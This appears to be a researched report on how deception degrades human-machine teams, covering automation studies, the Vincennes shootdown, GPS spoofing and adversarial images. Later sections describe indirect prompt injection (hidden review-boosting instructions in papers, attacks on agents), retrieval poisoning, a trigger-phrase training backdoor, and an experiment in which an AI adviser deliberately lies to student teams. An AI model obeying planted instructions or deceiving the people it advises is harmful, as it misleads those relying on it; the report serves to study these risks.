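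The crash of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 closely fits her argument. The aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnected, so the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later. In a thesis, Justin Gates attributes the crew's loss of awareness to poor preparation for an abrupt return to manual control, and recommends that crews practise such transitions in realistic scenarios.

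These problems don't show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. A machine that prevents a hundred ordinary mistakes may well be worth using even if its operator mishandles one rare failure. An opponent weakens the case for using it by making the rare failure happen more often.

### The trade-off in numbers

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked automation as higher if the machine had more authority or handled a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action rather than only analysing information.

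Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Leaving aside an adjustment for ties, it is:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A pair of conditions agrees if the one with more automation also has the higher score. Tau is +1 if the score rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and around 0 if there is no consistent direction.

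| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' own ratings of workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, a somewhat lighter workload, less awareness of the situation, and worse performance after the automation failed. Wickens and his colleagues compare this to taller trees falling harder.

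The benefit is much better established than the costs. Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not its size, so −0.29 does not mean operators lost 29% of their awareness. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they expected. In a two-sided test, which checks both directions, the results for awareness and for breakdowns would not reach the usual threshold for significance. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. One of the gains came from *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested intermediate levels of automation in a control task.

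The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because the researchers counted following wrong advice as evidence of low awareness. An operator who follows wrong advice may instead understand the situation but trust the machine more than their own judgment.

Six experiments compared conditions in which a machine only analysed information with conditions in which it also recommended or chose an action. The correlation between this shift and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure appears to rest on just two of the experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown, yet it is often read as a reason to let machines inform people but not advise them.

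Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory results. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, so the objection has some merit, though it applies equally to the evidence that automation helps. The accidents suggest that automation does real harm, but they can't show how often a higher degree of automation would have prevented other accidents.

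The breakdowns in these experiments were also unusually easy to notice, because the automation stopped and the operator had to do the task by hand. A deceived classifier keeps running and producing high-confidence labels, so the operator may never learn that they need to take over.

Supervising several machines at once makes that moment still easier to miss. A common estimate of how many systems one person can handle is:

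number of systems = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a system can run safely without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly alone for 100 seconds and needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can manage six. But if each drone also waits 20 seconds before the operator notices that it needs help, the number falls to three. Cummings and Mitchell included such waiting in their models of operators supervising several drones. The 2014 review included one of their experiments, in which the degree of automation had no consistent effect on awareness, so adding automation may not shorten these delays.

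### USS Vincennes: the right data and the wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes shot it down seven minutes later. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, with what the crew remembered. Distances below are in nautical miles.

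| Minutes after detection | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | New track 47 miles away, sending a code that airliners use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | Climbing through about 6,000 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 4 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles; someone calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
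| 5 | 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain holds fire |
| 6 | 11,000 feet, 15 miles away | Reports that the aircraft is descending; the captain decides to fire |
| 7 | Nearly 13,000 feet, 10 miles away | Two missiles launch |

Aegis recorded that the airliner was climbing steadily and sending a Mode III code, which an airliner would send but a military aircraft can send too. A person had to work out what these facts meant, and the ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify aircraft types. The inquiry does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner.

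The F-14 report came from a separate device for reading IFF codes. When the supervisor selected the airliner's track, the device began listening for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. It did not follow the track automatically, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds, so it was still set to the area around the airport as the airliner flew towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground at the airport probably sent the code that Iranian F-14s used, and unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship. The supervisor attached a real signal to the wrong aircraft, and an operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large display that everyone could see.

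The crew had airline schedules. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, explains that a sailor checked them but found no matching flight because the room was dark, the airport was in another time zone and the flight was 27 minutes late.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the aircraft never descended before the missiles hit. The Department of Defense offers "scenario fulfillment" as one possible explanation. Medical officers who studied the crew's testimony thought the operator making the reports had become convinced he was watching an attack and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. He may also have confused range with altitude, since the range was falling.

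According to Cox, the captain asked about the track by its old number, 4474, which the computer had reassigned to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so the answer he got was true of that jet. The inquiry's timeline gives this some support. It shows that about two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474, which was then 110 miles away at 448 knots. But a different operator made most of the reports, and the inquiry never connects the two events, so the cause remains uncertain.

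Anyone listening to the ship's radio could have caught the mistake. Its warnings to the airliner gave the plane's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large display could not show altitude. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. The adviser told the inquiry that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

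The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe doubted that altitude alone would have settled the decision, while General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report may have been pivotal. Fogarty, the admiral who led the investigation, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

Two people outside the ship could also have corrected the crew. The admiral who approved the engagement had no usable live data link, so he had to rely on what Vincennes told him. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had its own radar. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it was not emitting F-14 radar signals. Cox writes that the captain kept this to himself because he assumed the more advanced cruiser had better information.

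The false picture persisted after the engagement. Several sailors remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell. Crowe also told the public at first that the aircraft had been diving and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes.

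### Patriot and Gettysburg: when the display itself is wrong

Checking the console would have helped the crew of Vincennes, but the console itself misled the Patriot crew in 2003. They perceived its symbol correctly, but the symbol showed the system's conclusion rather than a fact, so the system had already done the level 2 work of interpretation for them. A Defense Science Board task force that reviewed the Patriot's wartime performance named poor situational awareness as one of its main shortcomings in 2005, together with unreliable IFF. The task force also criticised a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

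In 2024, the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg had some evidence besides their faulty display, but less than they would have had under better conditions. The War Zone reports that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group and took no part in planning that day's strikes on the Houthis. A helicopter landing had forced it to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar, and the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

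The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders realized what was about to happen too late to use it. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blames a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members insistently challenging a decision they think is wrong. A team can do this only if someone in it understands the situation differently from the commander.

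The 1988 naval inquiry found that Vincennes' captain had acted prudently, given the information he used. The later naval inquiry judged the decision on Gettysburg against all the information available to its captain, and found it "neither responsible nor prudent". The Vincennes captain's decision would have been harder to defend by that standard, because the correct altitude was available a few feet away. The later standard gives commanders a better reason to look for contrary evidence, but it is fair only if they have the time and staff to find it.

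### Awareness when someone is faking the picture

Noticing a false display requires something that disagrees with it. Let p be the operator's initial estimate of the chance that the display is false. Let x be the chance that a check contradicts a false display, and y the chance that it contradicts a true one, because checks go wrong too. After a contradiction, the chance that the display is false is:

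px / (px + (1 − p)y)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the display is false, and the operator calls a nearby unit whose report would contradict a false display 60% of the time and a true one 5% of the time. If the report contradicts the display, the chance that the display is false rises to 39%, which is reason enough to hold fire if there is time. But if the nearby unit is reading the same false feed, its report is just as likely to contradict a true display as a false one, so the estimate stays at 5% whatever the unit reports.

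Looking harder at the display doesn't help if a fake looks the same as the real thing. An attentive operator may even be worse off than a distracted one, because they will absorb the false picture more completely and be more confident in it.

An opponent can also manipulate what the operator expects to see. Before the Vincennes shootdown, U.S. intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The intelligence was given in good faith, but it prepared the crew to read an ambiguous track as an attack. A false warning could have had the same effect, and planting one would have been much easier than corrupting Aegis.

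Fear of deception can do damage even when there is none. Flight 655 was inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian IFF code, both good signs that it was an airliner. Crowe gave them little weight because an attacker might use the corridor to confuse his target and choose an IFF code as camouflage. That reasoning is fair for any single sign, but a crew that dismisses every reassuring sign as a possible trick cannot recognise an innocent aircraft.

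To recover, operators need evidence that an opponent would struggle to fake. According to Fogarty, the only way to positively tell an airliner from an attacker was for someone to look at it, but the United States did not have enough aircraft in the Gulf to keep a pilot there to do so.

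## How false information reaches the machine, the operator or both

If an opponent has deceived only the machine, the operator still sees the case accurately and can overrule the machine's advice. If the opponent has deceived only the operator, the machine's advice is as reliable as before. If the same false information has reached both, the correction has to come from outside the team.

| Misled party | Typical methods | What can still expose the deception |
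|---|---|---|
| Machine only | Altered images, planted text, poisoned sources | The operator, if they look at the original input |
| Operator only | Synthetic voices and video, floods of alerts | The machine, if the operator still consults it |
| Both | Decoys, false position signals | A separate source of information |

In the error formula, an attack on the machine alone raises m, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. An attack on the operator alone leaves m unchanged but can raise a and b by giving the operator false reasons to accept or reject advice. An attack on both raises both m and a.

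These categories describe what an attack achieves, so the same method can fall into different ones. A foam drone that fools a radar classifier misleads only the machine if a soldier with binoculars can see that it is a decoy, but at night it may mislead both.

### Altered images

An image classifier turns the brightness values of an image's pixels into a probability for each possible label. Changing one pixel slightly changes those probabilities slightly. An attacker can therefore search for many small changes that together favour a chosen wrong label. In symbols, the attacker looks for the altered image X′ that maximises:

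P(wrong label | X′), with |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here X is the original image and ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and ε is usually a small fraction of that range. People tend to see the result as the same picture with some noise on it.

Keeping a classifier secret is only a partial defence, because an attacker doesn't need a copy to fool it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool ten neural networks, then tried them on two others. The images fooled those two between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the subject and the test.

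Attacks on products in use have had more mixed results. Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign-reading systems of commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall the attacks did much worse than the academic literature suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they detect it, so an attacker hiding a sign has to prevent detection throughout the car's approach.

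### Whether altered images also fool people

An operator who can see the original image can check the classifier's output, but this check is weaker if the alteration that fooled the classifier also affects the operator's judgment.

Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupted the brain's processing of it. Participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some images so that networks would choose the wrong label. In a control condition, they flipped the alteration upside down before adding it, which added the same amount of noise but almost never fooled the networks.

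People made more mistakes with the altered images than with the control images. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.66, between the conventional benchmarks for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8).

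In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels after the researchers had altered the picture towards one of them. For example, they might have to call an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the target label more often than chance would predict, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to see. This bias was clear when people answered quickly but not statistically significant when they answered slowly. Elsayed and colleagues found that people with no time limit were generally not fooled.

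Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for subtler effects without a time limit. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants compared two altered versions of the same picture, for example choosing which version of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. The alterations were also much fainter, with ε between 2 and 16, compared with 32 in the main tests of the earlier experiment.

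People agreed with the networks 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. At the faintest level of alteration in one experiment, people agreed with them 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images agreed 85.3% of the time. Effect sizes at that level were about 0.2.

Choosing which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is very different from mistaking an omelette for a cat. Participants made relatively few errors when naming altered images, even at ε = 16. With the stronger alterations and no time limit, errors in telling cats from dogs rose from 8.9% to 13.5% (d = 0.45), but noise covering useful details may have caused some of the increase.

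Other evidence suggests that people and machines do not see these images alike. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between them was weak, varied from person to person and fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. The paper criticised earlier experiments that used more conspicuous images, and Veerabadran and colleagues addressed part of that criticism with their controls.

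A human check is therefore not fully independent of the machine, even when the opponent designed the attack only for the machine. The attack probably has little direct effect on what an operator sees, because even an air-defence officer with only a few seconds to look has far longer than 71 milliseconds. The wrong label on the screen is likely to influence the operator more, but participants in these experiments saw no such label.

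The overlap could grow as machine vision improves. Veerabadran and colleagues compared images altered using an older type of network with images altered using a newer type, which relies more on shapes, as people do. Participants found the newer network's images more like the false target (d = 0.91). The overlap may also help operators recognise why a machine has gone wrong. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often anticipate which label a machine would give to an image meant to fool it.

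### Planted text and poisoned sources

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. An opponent can therefore put an instruction into a web page, email or report that the model will later read, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. Some of the instructions were in white text or tiny type. They would have no effect on a reviewer who read the paper, and the reviewer would probably not notice them. But someone who read only the model's assessment would receive biased advice and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

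An attacker who can try many times is more likely to succeed at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In follow-up tests, nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

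In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on a model that operates a web browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards. These are the developer's own results from different tests, so they don't measure the improvement exactly.

A low attack success rate in testing also holds only against attackers who are no more persistent than the testers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences.

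These tests mostly counted forbidden actions, such as leaking data. A successful attack on a machine adviser would instead produce a wrong recommendation, which is harder to notice because the machine is supposed to give recommendations. For example, an intelligence tool that ranks one location slightly too low breaks no rule that a security filter could check.

An opponent can also plant false facts instead of instructions. Many machine advisers search a collection of documents before they answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) found that, in such systems, planting five texts per question in a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. A few texts can be enough because the search retrieves those that best match the question.

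An attacker can also corrupt the model earlier, while a company is training it. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when it saw a hidden trigger phrase, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Because the phrase only produced gibberish, the experiment doesn't show that planting a specific wrong judgment would be as easy.

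An operator can often catch a planted instruction by opening the document, since a sentence addressed to an AI system looks odd in an intelligence report. False facts are harder to catch because a convincing planted report will also mislead an operator who reads it.

### Synthetic voices, video and floods of alerts

An opponent can deceive the person who has the authority to act without interfering with the machine. People tend to believe incoming information whether or not they are busy, according to research that Allred and colleagues review. False information is more persuasive from a source that seems credible, and an opponent can exploit a real person's credibility by using a synthetic version of their voice. False information can also keep affecting people's judgment after it has been corrected.

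In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million. The extra faces looked like independent confirmation but came from the same fraudster.

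Most people can't reliably detect voice clones and other deepfakes. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a synthetic voice as fake only about 60% of the time. In a 2024 review of 56 papers, Alexander Diel and colleagues put people's accuracy at detecting deepfakes of all kinds at about 56%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

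When false information reaches only the operator, the machine can help, because a false radio message doesn't change the radar picture. If a voice that sounds like the commander's reports that an approaching aircraft is friendly, the classifier will still label the track as it did before. But the operator may trust the familiar voice over the screen and reject the classifier's correct advice.

An attacker can target the operator's attention with a flood of alerts. In September 2022 an attacker who had a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in to Uber's network. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one, according to Uber. The login system worked properly throughout, since it prompted the contractor to confirm whether they were the person logging in.

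Security analysts face a similar problem when an opponent sets off hundreds of harmless alerts before a real intrusion. An analyst who examines 12 alerts an hour in the order they arrive will take 25 hours to get through 300 harmless ones and reach the real one, even if the software describes every alert accurately. The software could help by putting the most serious alerts first, but an opponent who knows how it ranks them can make the harmless ones look serious.

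### Decoys and false positions

Decoys like the foam drones over Ukraine can mislead both the machine and the operator, because they imitate the features that both use to recognise real ones. False satellite-navigation signals have a similar effect, and the fullest record of them comes from civil aviation. A receiver for GPS or another satellite-navigation system calculates its position from signals that travel more than 20,000 kilometres and are very weak when they arrive. Jamming drowns out these signals so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces them with imitations so that the receiver calculates a wrong one.

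GPS spoofing is usually aimed at drones and missiles, and airliners are affected incidentally (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, found no case of a targeted attack on a civilian aircraft. This probably makes the deception easier for pilots to notice, because someone who wants to turn back a drone has no reason to make the false signal convincing to an airline pilot.

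### How a false position spreads through an aircraft

A spoofed receiver typically calculates a false position and altitude, and often a false date and time, then passes them to other systems. The OPSGROUP participants said it was a major problem that the crew could not isolate the receiver.

An aircraft sets its clock from satellite signals, and spoofing has moved the clock back or far ahead. Text messages between pilots and controllers carry the clock's time. Some ground systems reject messages with timestamps that are too old or in the future, and may end the connection. The crew then have to use the radio.

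The map depends on the flight management computer, which combines several estimates of position. Newer computers look for the most accurate source, and a spoofed receiver can report that its false position is very accurate. The computer also has a list of radio beacons on the ground, whose signals are one way to detect a false position. But if it has already accepted a position hundreds of miles away, it rejects the beacons near the aircraft as too distant, even though their signals are correct.

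Inertial navigation tracks an aircraft's movements without any outside signal, but many inertial systems made since about 2010 use GPS to correct their gradual drift. They can therefore take on the false position too, which makes them a less reliable check. These systems also calculate a purely inertial position, which spoofing doesn't affect. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, warns that some aircraft give satellite data priority even when the inertial and radio positions are still accurate.

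Terrain warnings come from two systems. The basic one measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter, which spoofing doesn't affect. The enhanced one looks ahead by comparing the aircraft's calculated position and altitude with a stored map of the terrain. Given a false position, it may warn of a mountain that isn't there or fail to warn of one that is. The corrupted altitude can also remain in the system after the spoofing stops, and may cause false warnings hours later near the destination or even on the next flight.

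### What crews saw and how they responded

Pilots have heard "Pull up!" at cruising altitude, far above any mountain. Their maps have shown them miles from their actual route, or somewhere else while they were on the runway ready for take-off. One airline pilot told Hunt that the navigation displays "become a work of fiction". But controllers near affected airports also regularly saw departing aircraft leave their assigned routes, sometimes towards restricted areas, often without the crews noticing.

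One control centre recorded 2,021 reports of interference in the first seven months of 2024, according to data published by OPSGROUP, and classified 595 of them as spoofing. In 382 cases the crew could not navigate on their own and needed headings from a controller. The centre also recorded 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs that the crew had not coordinated with controllers.

Crews who recognise the problem can disconnect the clock from GPS, silence the terrain alarm and navigate by ground beacons. A controller with radar can tell them where they are, because radar doesn't need the aircraft's estimate of its position. All of this takes attention, and Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a safety article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), warns that stress can tempt crews to focus on the technical fault and lose sight of the wider situation. They may not know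 at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects everyone nearby.

Advance warning would help crews, but they don't always get it. In November 2025 aircraft within 60 nautical miles of Delhi received false signals and terrain warnings, and ABP Live's *GPS Spoofing Hits Indian Airports* reports that nobody had issued an advisory.

### How common it is

Airline data show that GPS interference rose sharply through 2024 and then levelled off in 2025. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the main airline trade association, reports 28 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 40 in 2023, 56 in 2024 and a provisional 57 in 2025. These counts come from data that aircraft transmit automatically, but they measure lost signals rather than spoofing alone.

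Spoofing incidents have risen 193% since 2023, compared with 67% for reported jamming, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article.

The same summary includes an estimate that spoofing happens 50 times more often than people report it. Other data make a large gap plausible. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) gives 0.77 reported interference events per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024, while IATA's automatically collected data show 40 to 56 signal losses per 1,000 flights for 2023 and 2024. The comparison is rough because the two datasets may cover different flights and a crew may not report a brief loss.

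GPS interference has continued in 2026. In April a researcher who tracks it told Hunt that it affected about 900 flights a day. Finland's transport agency received 421 reports in January and February, compared with 1,704 in all of 2025. In November about 50 aircraft over the Netherlands lost reliable GPS for about 20 minutes, probably because of jamming. Those bound for Schiphol landed safely using other systems (IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026)).

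GPS interference has played a part in at least one disaster. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost GPS near Grozny and failed twice to land in fog. They turned back, lost their main flight controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin later said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. The interference did not bring the aircraft down, but Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, thinks the crew would very probably have landed an hour earlier without it.

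Four people died in May 2026 when an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) reports that the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation.

### Learning to ignore a true warning

The OPSGROUP participants were most worried about terrain warnings. Pilots who hear false ones week after week may hesitate when a real one sounds, and the participants feared this could undo decades of work to stop crews flying working aircraft into the ground. In guidance that Hunt quotes, the US Federal Aviation Administration says of cockpit systems, "Once trust in these systems is lost, it can be difficult to regain."

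Obeying the warning is the better choice even when most warnings are false. Suppose a crew flying a route can expect 200 false warnings for every real one. Pulling up every time is still right if hitting a mountain is more than 200 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, which it clearly is. But pilots learn the opposite from experience, because a pilot who ignores the first 50 false warnings suffers no harm and avoids 50 unpleasant manoeuvres.

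A manager at one European airline described a compromise to the news agency AFP, in an interview reported in TRT Global's *Porast lažnih GPS signala u blizini zona sukoba ometa operacije letova*. The airline asks its crews to perform the escape manoeuvre the first time the alarm sounds, even if they think it is false, and then to analyse what happened. If the alarm returns and they have found no danger, they switch it off. This is sensible as long as the analysis uses something other than GPS, such as the radio altimeter or a controller's radar.

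Obeying a warning also has risks, because a sudden climb can take an aircraft into the path of another or, at high altitude or low speed, lead to a stall. A crew with a good independent fix on their position may be right to disregard a warning from the enhanced system. They should still obey the basic system, because its radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below and isn't affected by spoofing. But both systems can issue a "pull up" warning, so a pilot who has learned to ignore it may also ignore a correct one from the basic system.

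## What experiments on teams with a deceptive adviser found

The pilots learned to ignore terrain warnings because of interference that was not aimed at them. An adviser corrupted to mislead its users could do more harm, because its mistakes can come where they do the most damage. Few experiments have tested this on people, and the ones with cadets and doctors did not.

In their 2025 review, Fan and colleagues searched for work on human factors in a public list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. The titles or abstracts of 5,719 papers contained at least one of 15 terms to do with people. They then used software to compare the abstracts with descriptions of six human topics, and checked the results by hand. Only nine papers, about one in a thousand, engaged meaningfully with human factors. Four concerned trust in AI, three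 ethics or social effects, and two perception. None was classified under effects on decisions.

The true number of relevant studies is probably higher. The list covers one branch of computer security, so it would miss many experiments by psychologists and interface designers, and some abstracts may not mention that people took part. But even several times as many studies would be very few compared with the thousands of papers on fooling the machine.

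### Twenty-five student teams

The fullest experiment comes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, with funding from the US Army Research Office. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) put 75 university students into 25 teams of three, each with an AI adviser as a fourth member. The teams played 25 rounds of a trivia game. The students knew that they had to form their own opinion of the AI, but not that it would turn against them.

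In each round, the students chose how hard the question should be, then answered it individually and reported how confident they were. Next they saw the AI's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the AI. The game then revealed the correct answer and the team's score. The score was the total number of points that the students had given to members with the right answer:

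score = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of points that student i gave to member j, and pⱼ is 1 if member j was right and 0 otherwise. The points therefore measure trust, and points given to a member who is wrong add nothing to the team's score. Suppose each student has 100 points and gives 40 to the AI and 20 to each student, including themselves. If the AI is wrong and only one student is right, the team scores 60 out of 300. If the students had ignored the AI and split their points equally among themselves, the team would have scored 100.

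For the first ten rounds, the adviser did not try to mislead anyone and was right 75% of the time. In the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score by mixing true answers with lies. Twelve teams faced a version based on a psychological theory of how trust develops, and thirteen faced one that had learned from data on how people shared out their points.

It made sense to trust the adviser at first, when it was honest and much more accurate than the students. A breakdown by difficulty, which seems to cover only 15 of the teams, implies that the students were right about 42% of the time in the first ten rounds. In one chat log from an early round, a student with "absolutely no idea" whether the answer was Berkshire or Hertfordshire moved to Hertfordshire only because the AI had chosen it.

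Average scores fell under both versions of the adviser once the deception began. The fall was statistically significant for the data-driven version (p < 0.01), meaning that a fall this large would be very unlikely if the adviser had made no difference. It was not significant for the psychology-based version (p = 0.12). The data-driven version also did significantly more damage (p < 0.05). A later conference version of *Learning to Lie* states that both versions of the adviser "can effectively harm the human team". The p-value of 0.12 is too high to support that claim for the psychology-based version, although 12 teams are also too few to show that it was harmless.

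All 25 teams faced a deceptive adviser, so the study compares each team's later rounds with its own earlier ones. Scores probably did not fall because the students got tired or chose harder questions, at least in the teams covered by the breakdown by difficulty. Those teams chose almost the same mix of easy, medium and hard questions throughout, and their accuracy was slightly higher in the later rounds, at about 45%. If teams normally improve with practice, the comparison may understate how much the deception lowered scores.

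It is harder to tell how much of the damage came from the deception itself, because an adviser that merely became less accurate would also have lowered the scores. A comparison group whose adviser made just as many mistakes at random would have separated the two effects.

### Distrusting the machine without finding the expert

The students became suspicious. Under the data-driven version, they gave fewer and fewer points to the adviser's answer as the game went on, a statistically significant decline (p < 0.001). The decline was weak under the other version. Musaffar and colleagues write that people learned to distrust the AI quickly, but also that they did so too late to avoid significant harm. Both can be true because a team that changes its mind within a few rounds still loses points in those rounds.

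These figures measure support for the adviser's answer, which is slightly different from trust in the adviser. A student who had chosen the same answer would also draw points to it. Some of the decline may therefore have occurred only because fewer students chose the same answer as the AI once it began lying.

The teams did not learn which of their own members to trust. Support for the most accurate student's answer rose under one version of the adviser and fell under the other. Support for the least accurate student's answer did the opposite, but all of these trends were weak. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that people may be slow to judge each other, or that the students were too similar in ability to tell apart.

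The second explanation is quite plausible in such a short game. Suppose one student knows the answer half the time and another 35% of the time. If their results are independent, the weaker student has about a one in three chance of doing at least as well as the stronger one over the first ten rounds. Over all 25 rounds, the chance is still about one in six. A team that gives up on its machine may therefore have no good way to choose whom to rely on instead.

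Fan and colleagues argued in their review that deception limits itself, because each visible error makes people rely on the machine less, which reduces the effect of the next error. Their own results on how trust changes over time come from simulated people, whose behavior follows the researchers' model. The Santa Barbara experiment gives the idea some support from real people, but it also shows that they can reduce their reliance too late to prevent a significant loss.

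The students learned the right answer after every round, an advantage that operators in the field seldom have. But the adviser needed that information too. Musaffar and colleagues think their attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, because it depends on accurate knowledge of who has been right. Removing the feedback would make the task harder for both the students and the adviser, and the experiment can't show which would be affected more.

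The stakes were also low, and the students lacked a military crew's training and procedures. The experiment included only 25 teams, so its estimates of the damage are imprecise even for students playing trivia.

### Language models in the same position

Musaffar and colleagues also replayed the games to four language models: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Before each round, each model received the record of who had been right, the current answers and the students' chat log. It then had to divide 100 points among the three students and the AI.

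DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the students over the whole game, and the other three models did slightly worse. The deception significantly lowered the scores of all four. The two that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, partly because they had done best before the deception began.

Unlike the students, the models were warned in their instructions that one or more teammates might be giving wrong answers on purpose, but they were still misled. A general warning does not help identify which answer is false in a particular round, and an AI with a good record over ten rounds looks like a reliable teammate.

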